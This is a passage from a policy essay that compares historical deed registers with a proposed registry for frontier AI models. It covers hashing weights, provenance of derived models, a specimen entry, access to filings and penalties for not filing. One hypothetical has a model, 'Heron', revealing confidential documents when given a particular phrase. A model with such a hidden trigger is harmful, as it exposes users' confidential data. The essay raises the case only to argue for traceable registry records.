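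The Middlesex register was much harder to search. Parliament had told the registrar to keep alphabetical lists of both places and people, but Darlington found that the office never fully did so. Clerks grouped sellers under the first letter of the surname and then listed them by date, so anyone looking for Smith had to read all the S's. The office kept a separate index of places only from 1709 to 1717, and the clerks entered Ealing in it under E, Y and Z because people also spelled it Yealing and Zealing. After 1717 they wrote the parish beside the seller's name instead.

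In 1891 the registrar had the names from 1821 onwards put into proper alphabetical order, but each year still had its own index. Someone who knew only that a sale had happened between 1830 and 1860 might have to check more than thirty indexes, because owners often filed late. The office did not start a cumulative index until 1920.

The Dublin office kept indexes of sellers and places, but Walsh considers neither entirely satisfactory for tracing a person or place over time. Howell notes that some deputy registrars in England made extra indexes, which remained their private property. A government could easily repeat this mistake by paying a contractor to build an AI registry's search system and letting the contractor own the data.

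A royal commission examined the county registers in 1857. Its report, reprinted as *Sale and Transfer of Land*, said that a buyer could tell which searches he needed only from the documents the seller showed him. These gave him names to look up, and the deeds he found under those names gave him more. An earlier commission, which the report quotes, thought that buyers almost never completed these searches. But a filed deed could defeat the claim of a buyer who had missed it. The 1857 commissioners concluded that without quick, accurate and complete searches, deed registration "would only be a snare to purchasers".

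The 1857 commissioners preferred title registration, so they had a reason to dwell on the faults of the county registers, but they acknowledged a general view that the registers did more good than harm. The earlier commission had suggested indexing all the deeds for one title together, so that a buyer could see them at once. The 1857 commissioners thought this would mix too many technicalities of property law into the index.

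Grouping related filings should be easier for AI than it was for deeds. The registry could give each large training run a number and list every version, derivative and product under it. Software can also search every field in seconds, though it can't find a connection that nobody filed. Developers would still need to use fixed identifiers, such as a company registration number, because companies change their names and the same model may appear as "Heron 1.0", "Heron-1" and "heron_v1".

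### Wild deeds and missing parents

American lawyers call a filed deed a "wild deed" if an ordinary search cannot find it because an earlier deed in the chain is missing. *Board of Education v. Hughes* (1912) concerned a vacant lot in Minneapolis that belonged to Carrie Hoerger. In April 1909 she sold it for $25 to two dealers, Duryea and Wilson, who did not file their deed. They sold the lot to the city's Board of Education that November, and the Board filed its own deed within ten weeks.

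The Board lost the lot to L. A. Hughes. Hughes had paid Hoerger in 1906, but her deed left the buyer's name blank, and he didn't fill it in until shortly before he filed the deed on 16 December 1910. The court held that the deed took effect only when he wrote his name, which made him the later purchaser. The dealers filed their deed five days after he filed his, so until then a search under Hoerger's name would have shown no sale to the dealers or the Board. The Board's deed was on file, and Hughes would have found it in an index of lots, but the court held that it gave him no notice because the seller it named was, in Bunn's words, "an apparent stranger to the title".

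Suppose the developer of Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier, never registers it. A software company obtains the weights, trains them further on legal contracts, and registers the result as Docket. A year later, researchers find that a particular phrase makes Heron reveal confidential documents. Officials search the registry for Heron's developer and find nothing. Docket's entry is filed under the software company's name, but nothing leads the officials to it, and four hundred law firms continue using Docket.

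The registry can prevent this by requiring every developer to name the parent model and by indexing that field. A search for Heron would then find Docket. The entry has to be specific, because "an open model from the internet" would be as useless to a searcher as the Board's deed was to Hughes.

The Board got no benefit from filing a wild deed, but a wild entry could be very useful to officials, who would learn from Docket's entry that Heron exists. The registrar should accept Docket's filing, because rejecting it would leave both models unregistered. The registrar should then open an empty entry for Heron and write to its developer. Until the developer replies, Docket's public entry should carry the words "parent not registered", so that customers can ask about it.

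The software company's filing should not count as registration of Heron, for much the same reason that the court in *Honeycomb v. Waldron* refused to accept a recital in place of the missing lease. The company probably knows little about how the developer trained Heron or who else has the weights.

### Identifying the weights without revealing them

A name is not enough to identify a model, because a developer can change the weights and keep the name. A cryptographic hash of the weights, which works like a fingerprint, is more exact. The widely used SHA-256 hash function turns a file of any size into a code of 64 letters and digits. For the word "hello" the code begins 2cf24dba, and for "Hello" it begins 185f8db3. Anyone who applies the function to an identical file gets the same code. There is no known practical way to make a different file with that code, or to reconstruct the file from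 the code.

If Heron has 400 billion weights and each takes two bytes, the file is 800 gigabytes. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast way to hash large arrays of numbers. The computer divides them into chunks, hashes the chunks at the same time, and hashes the list of results. The final code depends on every chunk and their order. A registry would therefore have to specify the chunk size, order and number format, or two honest people with the same weights could get different codes. It should also record which hash function the developer used, in case somebody later finds a weakness in it.

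Publishing the hash of secret weights reveals practically nothing about them, because nobody could guess 800 gigabytes of numbers. But hashing does not hide short facts. If a developer filed only the hash of its training compute, a rival could hash 1.9 × 10²⁶, 2.0 × 10²⁶ and so on until it found a match.

A commitment solves this problem by adding a long random number to the information before the calculation. According to *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), a commitment must be hiding, meaning it reveals nothing about the information, and binding, meaning the person who made it cannot later pass off different information as the original. The paper's example is an insurance company that might pass an audit with one model and then use another on its customers. A company can also commit to details such as its training data without revealing them, according to *A Framework for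 Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025).

If the weights change after filing, their hash no longer matches the filed one, because every weight goes into the calculation. Even saving the model in another format gives a different hash. The old hash is still good evidence of what the developer had on the day of filing, but the developer has to file a new hash for each new version and name the earlier version it was made from.

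*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a possible way to prove such a connection. A program makes a short fingerprint of the weights before and after each training step, along with a record of the data. It signs each record and links it to the previous one. A checker can then repeat a random sample of the steps to see whether they give the recorded results. Liu and Sharma designed this to check claims in research papers, but it could also show that Docket came from Heron, since the chain would start with Heron's weights and end with Docket's.

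The tests used models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. For the largest, training took up to 19% longer and used up to 11% more memory. Heron is about 200 times larger than that model. The practical version of the system also depends on developers being unable to tamper with a disguised program running on their own computers, which is doubtful for a rich company with excellent engineers. A company that wanted to hide a model's parent could also choose not to keep the record. For now, a registry would have to rely on a signed statement of parentage.

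A hash is less directly useful to customers who use a model over the internet, because they never hold the file. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a protected computing environment that signs a statement linking each answer to the hash of the weights that produced it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes a check that needs less computation and follows a random path through the model's calculations from the answer back to the input. This check assumes that somebody has already correctly committed to the right weights. In Middlesex, the buyer brought the deed to the office, but no developer will bring its weights to a registry. The nearest equivalent is for a second person to watch the developer's computer calculate the hash and then sign the entry as a witness.

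### A specimen entry

The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a documentation form that sets how much detail each reader gets. The Commission's AI Office can ask for the exact number of weights, while national authorities and companies that build on the model get only a range, such as 100 billion to 500 billion.

The specimen below applies the same idea to Heron, which an invented company called Alder Street AI is about to release. Officials can read the second and third columns. The developer keeps the details in the last column and files a commitment to them.

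| Field | Anyone can read | Officials can also read | Sealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | No. 2027-0412, received 2 August 2027, 10:42 | – | – |
| Developer | Alder Street AI Ltd, company number, address for legal papers | Emergency telephone number | – |
| Model | Heron 1.0 | Names used inside the company | – |
| Parents | None | – | – |
| Weights | SHA-256 hash | File format and order | – |
| Compute | More than 10²⁶ operations | 2.0 × 10²⁶ operations, 1 March to 10 June 2027 | – |
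| Size | 100–500 billion weights | 400 billion weights | Detailed design |
| Data | Web pages, licensed books, computer code | 83 trillion tokens | Full list of sources |
| Tests | Names and dates of tests | Scores, including 40% for breaking into networks | Methods that produced dangerous answers |
| Use | General assistant for businesses | In use by staff since 12 June; main customers | – |
| Status | In use; weights not published | Number of copies | Where the copies are and how the company protects them |
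| Signatures | Responsible director | Engineer who calculated the hash; witness | – |
| Seal | Commitment to the sealed details | – | Random number |

The office would add the number and time, then return a signed certificate, as the Middlesex registrar did. McKernon and colleagues suggest giving each model a unique identifier and a digital certificate, and letting developers display a symbol like the padlock browsers show for secure websites. The identifier is a better idea than the symbol, because customers can use it to look up the model's entry. The symbol would make it even easier to mistake registration for approval.

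Docket's entry would look much the same, except that the parent field would contain Heron's number and hash. If Heron's developer later renamed the model, a search for Heron's hash would still find Docket.

Under the European form, companies that build on the model do not receive the hash. This seems wrong, since a company that has downloaded the weights could use the hash to check them for tampering. Publishing the hash would also help a researcher identify a stolen copy of the model. Rivals could see how often a developer changed its weights, but that is a fairly small drawback.

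### Who should be able to read the entry

The deed registers worked because the people who stood to lose money could search them. Buyers had a reason to file their deeds and later buyers had a reason to look for them, a combination that Open Casebook credits with producing good records. Later buyers could also see when something was wrong. Similarly, a company about to spend $5 million on an AI model has much more reason to notice that the model's entry is missing or out of date than an official with a thousand entries to read.

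This is a strong argument for making everything public, but some of the information is dangerous. Burglars and foreign spies would like to know which buildings hold copies of Heron, and anyone could use the methods that made it give dangerous answers. A rival could learn a lot from an exact description of the training data.

The 1857 commissioners also objected that a public register would preserve evidence of defects in old deeds and invite people to challenge them, even though many of the landowners had held their land for years without trouble. A developer might similarly worry that lawyers would search its published test scores for evidence against it, and the easiest way to avoid bad scores would be to run fewer tests.

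Hadfield proposed in 2026 that only officials should be able to read the register, which would give developers less to fear. Business customers could still check that a model was registered, but a law firm that uses Docket would also need to know that Docket came from Heron. Otherwise, the firm would not realize that a warning about Heron applies to Docket.

A public summary with a sealed annex is the best of the three choices and the closest to the memorial. Wilson's idea of a beacon suggests that the registry should publish a field if an outsider could do something useful with it, and keep it confidential if its main use would be to copy or attack the model. Customers can act on the model's status and parent, and an injured person needs an address for legal papers. Hardly anyone outside government needs to know that Heron's developer used 83 trillion tokens rather than 60 trillion.

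If the office held the annexes itself, one break-in would expose the security arrangements of every frontier developer. If developers keep the annexes and file only cryptographic commitments, there is much less to steal, and officials can still tell if a developer rewrites its annex after an accident. But a developer could lose its annex, or claim to have lost it. In Ireland, the Public Record Office fire of 1922 destroyed deeds that owners had enrolled with the Court of Chancery, and historians now rely on the memorials, which were in a different building. Developers should therefore have to leave an encrypted copy of the annex with an independent custodian.

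Sealing works less well for people who have no bargaining power. C could refuse to pay A until A explained an unfamiliar deed. Companies that build on a model have some of this power, and developers that sign the European code promise to answer these companies' reasonable questions about the model's abilities and limits, normally within fourteen days. But a client whose confidential papers Docket has leaked may have no contract with either developer. A court would need the power to open the relevant part of the annex for that client, and could use the commitment to check whether the developer had handed over the original.

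## Choosing what happens to those who do not file

A good form and a good index are useless if Alder Street AI, the invented company behind Heron, never files, so legislators have to decide what it should lose by not filing. They can't simply copy the deed Acts, because an unregistered model has no second buyer to claim it. But later legislatures adapted the void rule to property other than land, and their versions are easier to borrow from.

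### How many owners filed

The best testimony that the void rule worked is still the 1859 statement by J. E. Dibb, the Yorkshire deputy registrar, that nearly everyone there filed promptly. In the same passage, quoted by Howell, he admitted that the lack of compulsion made the register "irregular". Dibb could see how quickly deeds reached his office, but he had no way of counting those that never arrived. He was also defending deed registers when influential reformers wanted title registration instead.

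Many owners in Middlesex waited to register their deeds until they wanted to sell, so the void rule got deeds onto the register mainly when another person was about to rely on them.

In 1830 the Real Property Commissioners rejected a stronger rule, which would have made an unfiled deed invalid for everyone. That rule would have rewarded dishonest sellers. If B had forgotten to file, A could have taken back the Islington field after spending B's £200. A penalty for failing to file in an AI registry can also reward the wrong party, because somebody usually gains when a filing is missing.

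### A buyer who already knew

The courts soon had to decide whether the void rule protected a later buyer who knew about the unfiled deed. The leading case is *Le Neve v Le Neve*, which Lord Chancellor Hardwicke decided in the High Court of Chancery on 9 December 1747, though some reports give 1748. When Edward Le Neve first married, he settled land in Middlesex on his family, but nobody filed the settlement. When he married again, he settled the same land on his second wife, and this second settlement was filed.

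The law treated marriage as valuable consideration, so the second wife counted as a purchaser and should have won under the wording of the 1708 Act. But her attorney knew about the first settlement. Hardwicke treated the attorney's knowledge as hers and gave the first settlement priority, even though she may not have known about it herself.

Hardwicke reasoned that a person who takes land knowing of someone else's earlier right commits "a species of fraud". He gave the example of a buyer who hires an attorney to register a deed. The attorney neglects to do it, buys the estate himself and registers his own deed. If registration alone decided ownership, the attorney would keep the land.

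New York's Chief Justice Kent faced a case nearly as bad in *Jackson ex dem. Gilbert v. Burgott* (1813). A man named Irwin had bought a lot for $1,200 and transferred it to Gilbert, who was slow to record his deed. Irwin then had the original owner sign the lot over again, for $100, to Irwin's hired man, Tiffany. Irwin supplied the money and openly said he wanted to defeat Gilbert's deed. The lot went through two more owners before Burgott bought it, despite a warning that Gilbert was the true owner. Kent awarded the lot to Gilbert. He reasoned that a register exists so that later buyers can learn of earlier sales, and that a buyer who already knows of a sale loses nothing when its entry is missing.

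There is also a good case for disregarding what buyers knew. Parliament put no exception for knowledge in the 1708 Act, and a pure race rule, under which the first filing always wins, spares everyone the expense of witnesses. Kent was surprised that a French ordinance of 1747 let the first filing win even when the filer had the most direct notice of an earlier claim, though he added that the jurist Pothier had doubted the wisdom of this. In England, the commissioners of 1830 debated the question at length and concluded that buyers' knowledge should not matter at all.

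Proving what somebody knew was also difficult. In the Massachusetts case *M'Mechan v. Griffing* (1825), Wilde considered a man who held an unrecorded deed to the plot next to his own. He had mended an old fence, cut some trees, removed a hovel and let his cattle stray across. The court decided that these acts were not enough to show a rival claimant that the plot had changed hands, and it ordered a new trial. Hardwicke himself had refused to act on "suspicion of notice, though a strong suspicion". Massachusetts later tightened its statute to require actual notice, a history the judges traced in *Wenz v. Pastene* (1911).

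English law eventually moved away from Hardwicke for some interests in land. In *Midland Bank v Green* (1981), a farmer had given his son an option to buy the family farm, and the son's solicitor failed to register it. The farmer then sold the farm, worth about £40,000, to his wife for £500 to defeat the option. The House of Lords held that the option was void against her, whatever she knew, because the statute protected any purchaser for money. The son had to seek compensation from his solicitor.

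Hardwicke's exception seems right where one person takes another's property on purpose, but a developer should not be able to use a version of it to excuse a failure to file. Suppose Alder Street releases Heron with a large advertising campaign, files nothing, and argues that the government could read about the model in the newspapers. The newspapers did not report Heron's training compute, its score for breaking into networks or an emergency telephone number. Developers could also use this excuse most easily for their most famous models.

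A hospital that bought Heron knowing it was unregistered deserves a penalty, but one that relied on a convincing forged certificate does not. If the hospital's software contractor knew, the law should follow Hardwicke's treatment of the attorney and treat the hospital as knowing too. Otherwise, hospitals will find it convenient to let contractors do all the checking.

### Charges, patents and copyrights

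British companies often borrow by giving the lender a charge, which is security over the company's property. The lender or the company normally has 21 days to register it. If neither does, the charge is void against a liquidator, an administrator or a creditor of the company, under section 859H of the *Companies Act 2006* as it stood in 2024. The company still owes the money and must repay it immediately.

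Suppose a company fails with £10 million of property. It owes a bank £8 million, secured by a charge, and owes other creditors £12 million. If the bank registered its charge, it takes its £8 million and the others share £2 million. If it didn't, every creditor gets 50p in the pound, ignoring costs, so the bank gets £4 million and the others get £6 million. The other creditors gain £4 million, though most of them probably never looked at the register.

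The rule is harsh on lenders who make mistakes. *Late registration of charges after liquidation*, a note by the law firm TLT, describes a lender whose first form the registrar rejected. The lender's solicitors sent a corrected form and assumed the registrar had accepted it, but it was rejected too. The lender found out more than a year later, when the borrower was already in liquidation, and the court refused to extend the deadline because the other creditors would have lost money.

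A court can be more generous before a company fails. Under the provision quoted in a judgment from Judiciary NI (2026), it can allow more time to file if the deadline was missed by accident, if the delay would not hurt creditors or shareholders, or if relief would be just for some other reason. It can also attach conditions.

Hardwicke's exception doesn't apply to these charges. In *Re Monolithic Building Co* (1915), a company's managing director lent it money on security, knowing that it had already mortgaged the same land and that the mortgage was unregistered. He registered his own charge, and the Court of Appeal gave him priority. Failing to register a charge was also a criminal offence until 2013. Ministers abolished the offence but kept the rule that voids unregistered charges, presumably because lenders with millions at stake already had enough reason to register.

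The system could already apply to a loan secured on a model's weights. The registration provisions quoted in *Trevor Binyon & Anor v Suzerain Investment Holdings Limited & Ors* define intellectual property to include patents, copyright and licences to use them. Most developers protect their weights as trade secrets, which the definition does not list, but a charge is registrable whatever kind of property it covers.

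American patent law has a closer copy of the deed rule. Under section 261 of the patent statute, as published by the federal patent office (USPTO), an unrecorded transfer of a patent is void against a later purchaser or mortgagee who paid without notice of the earlier transfer. The first buyer can avoid this by recording the transfer within three months, or before the later purchase. *Patent Defenses*, a guide by the law firm Klarquist, says the section adopts the principle of the land recording acts.

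Waltmire's *Record Patent Assignments or Risk Loss of Rights* (2015) describes how a company called SEE lost six patents in this way. SEE relied on an agreement it had never recorded. Whitaker later acquired rights in the patents without knowing about the agreement, and in 1981 a federal appeals court held that Whitaker owned them.

The three-month period for recording a patent purchase protects buyers who record within it, at the expense of later buyers who search the records. If B buys a patent on 1 March and records the purchase on 20 May, C can search the records on 1 April, find nothing, pay for the patent, and still lose it to B. An AI registry that gave developers three months to file would create the same difficulty, since a customer who found no entry for Heron in April would not know whether Alder Street was breaking the law or still had time to file.

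American copyright law has two rules, the first of which resembles the others. When two transfers conflict, the earlier one prevails if the buyer records it within a month of signing, or two months if it was signed abroad, or at any time before the later buyer records. Otherwise, the later buyer prevails if they recorded first, acted in good faith, had no notice of the earlier transfer, and either paid for the transfer or promised royalties.

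Under the second rule, which comes from copyright law, a missing filing benefits whoever copied the work rather than a rival buyer. A copyright owner generally can't sue for infringement of an American work until the Copyright Office has registered it or refused to. In *Fourth Estate v. Wall-Street.com* (2019), the Supreme Court held that applying was not enough. An owner can still register late and sue over past copying, but usually can't recover legal fees or statutory damages, which can reach $150,000 per work and don't require proof of actual loss.

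AI developers have already benefited from rules that penalize owners for not filing. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The settlement paid about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 works, but it excluded books whose owners had not registered the copyright in time.

### Contracts and lawsuits

A legislature could bar courts from enforcing a developer's contracts for an unregistered model. New York's highest court declined to infer such a penalty for unlicensed milk dealers, but California's legislature wrote one into its law on builders. An unlicensed contractor there cannot sue for payment, and since 2001 customers have been able to demand back everything they have paid. In *Hydrotech Systems v. Oasis Waterpark* (1991), an unlicensed company that helped build a wave pool said the park had promised to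 pay without intending to. The California Supreme Court still barred the company from suing for the money.

If a missing registry entry made a contract unenforceable, the first person to notice the gap could have a reason to hide it. Suppose a hospital group pays $3 million a year for Heron, all due in December, and its lawyer notices in February that Heron has no entry. The group's best plan would be to use Heron all year, tell nobody, and refuse to pay in December. The group could also suffer, because the same contract contains Alder Street's promises to protect patients' records and repair faults.

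A better rule would let only the customer leave the contract early and recover payment for the unused months. The penalty would still leave two important gaps, because Alder Street's own staff have no customer contract to cancel and people who download free weights pay nothing. Making a free licence unenforceable might do harm, since it would release users from the developer's ban on dangerous uses.

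Going without the liability shield discussed earlier would cost an unregistered developer more, but the state would first have to give that shield to every developer that filed. Maritime law offers an alternative that would require the state to give up less. In *The Pennsylvania* (1873), a steamer hit a sailing ship that was ringing a bell in fog when the rules required a foghorn. The Supreme Court ruled that a ship that breaks a safety rule must prove that its breach could not have caused the collision.

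A registry law could similarly require an unregistered developer to prove that its model did not cause the harm. This would make it easier for victims of unregistered models to win their cases, while victims of registered models would keep their ordinary rights. The rule would also apply to a model that only a company's staff used, if it hurt somebody outside the company. It would affect developers that publish free weights too, unless they had no money to pay a judgment.

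Legislators could also follow the copyright rule and bar Alder Street from suing anyone for copying or distilling Heron until it had registered the model. Alder Street could sue once it filed, so a thief would gain time but no right to keep the weights. Customers would lose nothing. The penalty would matter most to developers that guard their weights closely, including those that keep models for internal use, and would hardly affect a company that gives its weights away.

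### Buyers who check, and the off-switch

Hadfield would put the main burden of enforcement on business customers. She compares them with employers, who face penalties if they don't check that a new worker may legally work in the country, and with banks, which must check that a company is registered before lending to it. Customers would pressure developers to file, and the state would need fewer inspectors. A foreign developer that ignored the registrar's letters would still want to sell to American companies, so it would have a reason to file.

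In 2023 Hadfield and colleagues went further and proposed making it unlawful for anyone, including individuals, to use an unregistered model's services. That would have been hard to enforce against individual chatbot users. Hadfield's later version is more practical because it would penalize only commercial purchasers.

Checks like those employers make can be passed with a borrowed identity. Many American employers check new workers against a federal database called E-Verify. *Findings of the E-Verify Program Evaluation* (Westat, 2009) estimated that the system wrongly approved about 54% of the unauthorised workers it screened, mostly because they had used somebody else's identity. The employers had complied with the law. A dishonest developer could likewise give customers the registry number of an older model, and a customer who reaches the model over the internet cannot calculate the hash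 of its weights to check the number.

AI customers do have an easier job in one respect. A hotel may hire two hundred people a year, but it probably buys only two or three AI services. Its lawyers can ask for a written promise that the model matches its registry entry, and the hotel can sue if the promise is false.

Buyer checks also let officials take a model out of use. Hadfield describes a developer disclosing a dangerous capability that its competitors have not yet tested for. If officials suspend the registration of the models at risk, businesses have to stop using them, and deployment can end quickly. She suggests that customers' software might check a model's status each time it sends the model a request.

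With 10 billion calls a day, the registry would have to answer about 116,000 queries a second, and a fault in its computers could stop every registered model in the country. A certificate that lasts 24 hours would be more sensible. If 100,000 businesses each collected one a day, the registry would receive just over one request a second. A suspension would then take up to a day to reach everyone, and legislators would have to decide whether a business may keep using a model if its certificate has expired and it can't reach the registry. It should be able to if the problem is a missing form, but not if the model is helping somebody make a virus.

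The main objection to the off-switch is that it harms innocent customers. If officials suspend Heron because Alder Street missed a deadline, a hospital that uses it to sort emergency patients loses the system too. Suspending Docket, the legal model made from Heron, over Alder Street's late paperwork would be pointless, because Docket's own developer has filed properly. But if Heron reveals confidential documents, Docket probably does as well. The law therefore needs one power to suspend models for missing paperwork, after a period of notice, and another to stop dangerous models immediately.

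Internal deployment has no buyer, so buyer verification does not apply to it. Hadfield leaves open whether a business that downloads free weights for its own work should have to check the registry, partly because open-weight models were considerably smaller than GPT-4 and so fell below her frontier. That size comparison was doubtful even when she wrote it, since in 2024 Meta reported training its largest Llama 3.1 model with 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, and the research group Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at about 2.1 × 10²⁵. Businesses that download weights should have to check too, because they can look up a hash more easily than anyone.

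### Refusing chips and imposing fines

Companies that rent out computing power could refuse to serve unregistered models. If a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a developer needs 20,000 chips for about 145 days to reach 10²⁶ operations. The rental company would notice an order of that size and could ask for a registry number before filling it.

Refusing to train a model hurts few people apart from the developer, who can save the half-trained weights, file, and carry on a week later. Refusing to run a finished model cuts off all its customers at once, as a suspension would. The rule would catch internal deployment on rented chips, but Google and Meta own large data centres and would not refuse themselves service. It could delay the publication of free weights, but once thousands of people have copies, many of them can run the model on their own machines.

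Fines are the only penalty here that can apply directly to every kind of unregistered model, whoever uses it. They fall on the developer's shareholders and rarely disrupt customers. But officials have to discover the model first, and a fine may be impossible to collect if a student or a foreign company has published the weights.

| Penalty | Who gains from a missing filing | Harm to innocent customers | Internal deployment | Free open weights |
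|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unenforceable contracts | Customers who owe money | They may lose guarantees | Not covered | Almost no effect |
| Lost shield, or burden of proof on the developer | Injured people | None | Covered if outsiders are hurt | Covered if the developer can pay |
| No lawsuits against copiers | Copiers, until the developer files | None | Covered for stolen weights | Almost no effect |
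| Buyer verification and suspension | Registered competitors | They may lose a service they need | Not covered | Covered for businesses, if they must check |
| Refusal of computing services | Registered competitors | Serious if it stops a finished model | Rented chips only | Before publication only |
| Fines | The government | Little | Covered if discovered | Covered, but hard to collect |

### What the penalties would cost OpenAI

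The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026) reports that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A fine of $1 million, California's maximum for one violation of SB 53, is 0.01% of that quarter's revenue, or about thirteen minutes' worth. If officials caught one missing filing in ten and imposed that fine each time, the average fine per missing filing would be $100,000.

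Suppose buyers who account for 20% of OpenAI's revenue refused to use unregistered models. The company would lose $2 billion a quarter, two thousand times the fine. Registered competitors would win many of those customers, so their salespeople would have a reason to check the register for missing OpenAI models and point them out.

The $2 billion is too high, though, because OpenAI would file as soon as it noticed the damage. In one week it would lose about $154 million in sales, but it would save the cost of serving those customers. If that cost is half the price, the loss falls to $77 million. If also only one buyer in ten checks, the loss falls to $7.7 million, which is still nearly eight times the maximum fine and 77 times the average fine.

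A developer that cares only about money will file if

k < pF + asmRt

where k is the cost of filing, p the chance of being caught and F the fine. R is weekly revenue, s the share of it from buyers who must check, a the fraction of those buyers who do, m the profit on each dollar of sales, and t the number of weeks before the developer gives in and files. With the figures above, the right-hand side is $0.1 million plus $7.7 million.

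If k is only a few days of an engineer's time, almost any of these penalties will work. But if a developer has to wait two weeks after filing before it can release a model that should earn $1 billion a quarter, the wait costs it $154 million in sales, or $77 million in profit. No developer would accept that to avoid a loss of $7.8 million. The lost profit and the penalty would be roughly equal only if every buyer checked. A registry therefore needs very heavy penalties if it delays releases, but modest ones are enough if it only collects information.

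Fines can be large enough if they depend on turnover. If every quarter matched its third, OpenAI would have annual revenue of $40 billion, and the European maximum fine of 3% would be $1.2 billion. A one-in-ten chance of that fine is an expected loss of $120 million, more than the loss from buyers' refusal in any of the one-week cases except the first. This estimate assumes officials would impose the maximum for a missing form, which seems unlikely. For a start-up with $5 million in sales, however, the flat $1 million fine would be a fifth of revenue.

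### Journals, employers and government departments

Medical research offers the best evidence that refusing unregistered work can succeed where a legal duty did not. A 1997 American law required researchers to register trials of treatments for serious diseases but set no penalty. In 2002, federal drug officials found that companies had registered only about half of their cancer trials. Then the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members included the most prestigious journals, announced that they would not publish unregistered trials. From July 2005, new trials had to register before enrolling patients, and trials already under way had until 13 September to register.

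*Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (Zarin, Tse and Ide, 2005) reports that the number of trials on the American register rose from 13,153 to 22,714 over those months. Entries also improved, with the share of industry trials that gave only a vague name for the treatment falling from 10% to 2%. The journal editors' deadline probably wasn't the only cause, since New York's attorney general had sued a drug company in 2004 for hiding unfavourable trials, but the timing of the rise fits the deadline closely.

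Sponsors have been much slower to obey the legal duty to report results. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) found that sponsors had reported only 41% of 4,209 trials on time. Reporting results takes more work than registering a trial, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Still, officials had not collected any fines, and sponsors must have known this.

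Journals did not always keep their promise. In *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials*, Mathieu and colleagues (2009) found that 28% of 323 trials published in leading journals in 2008 were unregistered, and another 14% were registered only after they had finished. A business offered a cheap and excellent AI model faces much the same temptation as an editor offered an exciting paper. Some businesses will buy first and check the register later, so *a* in the formula is unlikely to be close to one.

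Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law requiring employers who use certain automated hiring tools to have them audited for bias each year and to publish a summary. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports. Nobody outside the other 373 employers could tell which of them, if any, had broken the law, because some did not use such tools and others had decided for themselves that the law did not cover theirs.

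The city also made little effort to find violations. According to the New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), the responsible department received two complaints in two years. It reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible ones. A job applicant who suspects an unfair algorithm can complain, but gains nothing directly when an audit report is missing.

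Britain's register of algorithms used by government had even weaker enforcement. In February 2024 ministers required central government departments to publish records of their tools, but set no penalty for failing to do so. Departments were expected to comply because the government had told them to, and nobody outside could refuse them anything if they didn't. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported in *Use of AI in Government* (2025) that the register contained only 33 records by January 2025.

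The journals succeeded partly because there were few of them and researchers badly needed what they offered. Relying on a few gatekeepers is more promising than expecting every business that uses a chatbot, such as a dentist's office, to check that it is registered. For AI, the gatekeepers might include cloud companies, app stores, the largest corporate customers and government purchasing departments. Websites where developers share weights could also refuse to host a model without a registry number, which would cover many free releases. A determined developer could avoid these sites, as the French company Mistral did in 2023 when it released a model by posting a link for direct file-sharing, but most developers want the audience that a popular site provides.

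### A late filing, from start to finish

Suppose Alder Street has annual revenue of $2 billion, releases Heron on 2 August 2027, and doesn't file. A competitor tells the registrar on 16 August. The registrar writes to the company the same day and gives it 21 days to file, the same time that British lenders have to register a charge. If Alder Street files by 6 September and the failure was accidental, it should pay only a small late fee. A harsher rule would discourage companies from reporting old mistakes when they discover them.

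After 6 September, the public register would show Heron as unfiled, and businesses could not sign new contracts for it. Alder Street would pay 0.1% of its annual revenue, or $2 million, for each further week. Existing customers would have until early December to move to another model, so a hospital would have time to test a replacement before switching off the old system. Customers could also leave their contracts without paying for the remaining months. Officials could shorten these periods only by showing that Heron was dangerous, and a court should review that decision within days.

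For a free release, the company should have to file before uploading the model's weights, with a fine for any delay. If Alder Street uploads Heron's weights on 2 August, thousands of people will have downloaded them by the time a letter arrives on 16 August, and a suspension will not recover those copies.

If only Alder Street's own engineers ever use Heron, there will be no customers to refuse it, and no competitor will notice that it is missing from the registry. The weekly fine would still apply, but the registrar can't send the first letter until somebody finds out that Heron exists.

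## Testing whether filings are true and complete

Once Alder Street files, the registrar has to consider whether the entry is true, which the deed offices never tried to determine. A Middlesex certificate proved when a memorial had reached the office, but not that the seller owned the land.

American deed offices still work in much the same way. In December 2008, reporters at the New York *Daily News* drew up a false deed to the Empire State Building. They named Fay Wray, the star of *King Kong*, as a witness and the bank robber Willie Sutton as the notary. The city recorded the deed in about ninety minutes. The real owners lost nothing, because a forged deed transfers nothing even when recorded, but a lender who relied on the record could have lost the whole loan.

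### Title searches and title insurance

American buyers pay a professional to search the records for earlier owners, unpaid mortgages, taxes and court judgments. Many title companies keep private copies of the public records, rearranged by plot, because searching the official indexes by name is slow.

The cost of a professional's mistake could still fall on the buyer. In *Watson v. Muirhead* (1868), a Pennsylvania conveyancer found court judgments against an earlier owner. A lawyer told him the judgments did not affect the land, so he reported the title as clear. The lawyer was wrong and the buyer lost money, but the state's supreme court held that the conveyancer did not have to pay because he had not been careless. Pennsylvania authorised title insurance in 1874, and the first title insurance company opened in Philadelphia two years later.

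A title insurer searches the records and promises to pay if it missed something. Suppose a family pays $400,000 for a house, and a deed from 1998 turns out to be a forgery. The true owner takes the house and the insurer pays the family up to $400,000, even if no searcher could have spotted the forgery. Because mistakes cost the insurer money, it has a reason to search carefully. American title insurers typically pay about a twentieth of their premiums in claims, since they spend most of the money on searches and sales commissions.

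### Unchecked claims to Native land

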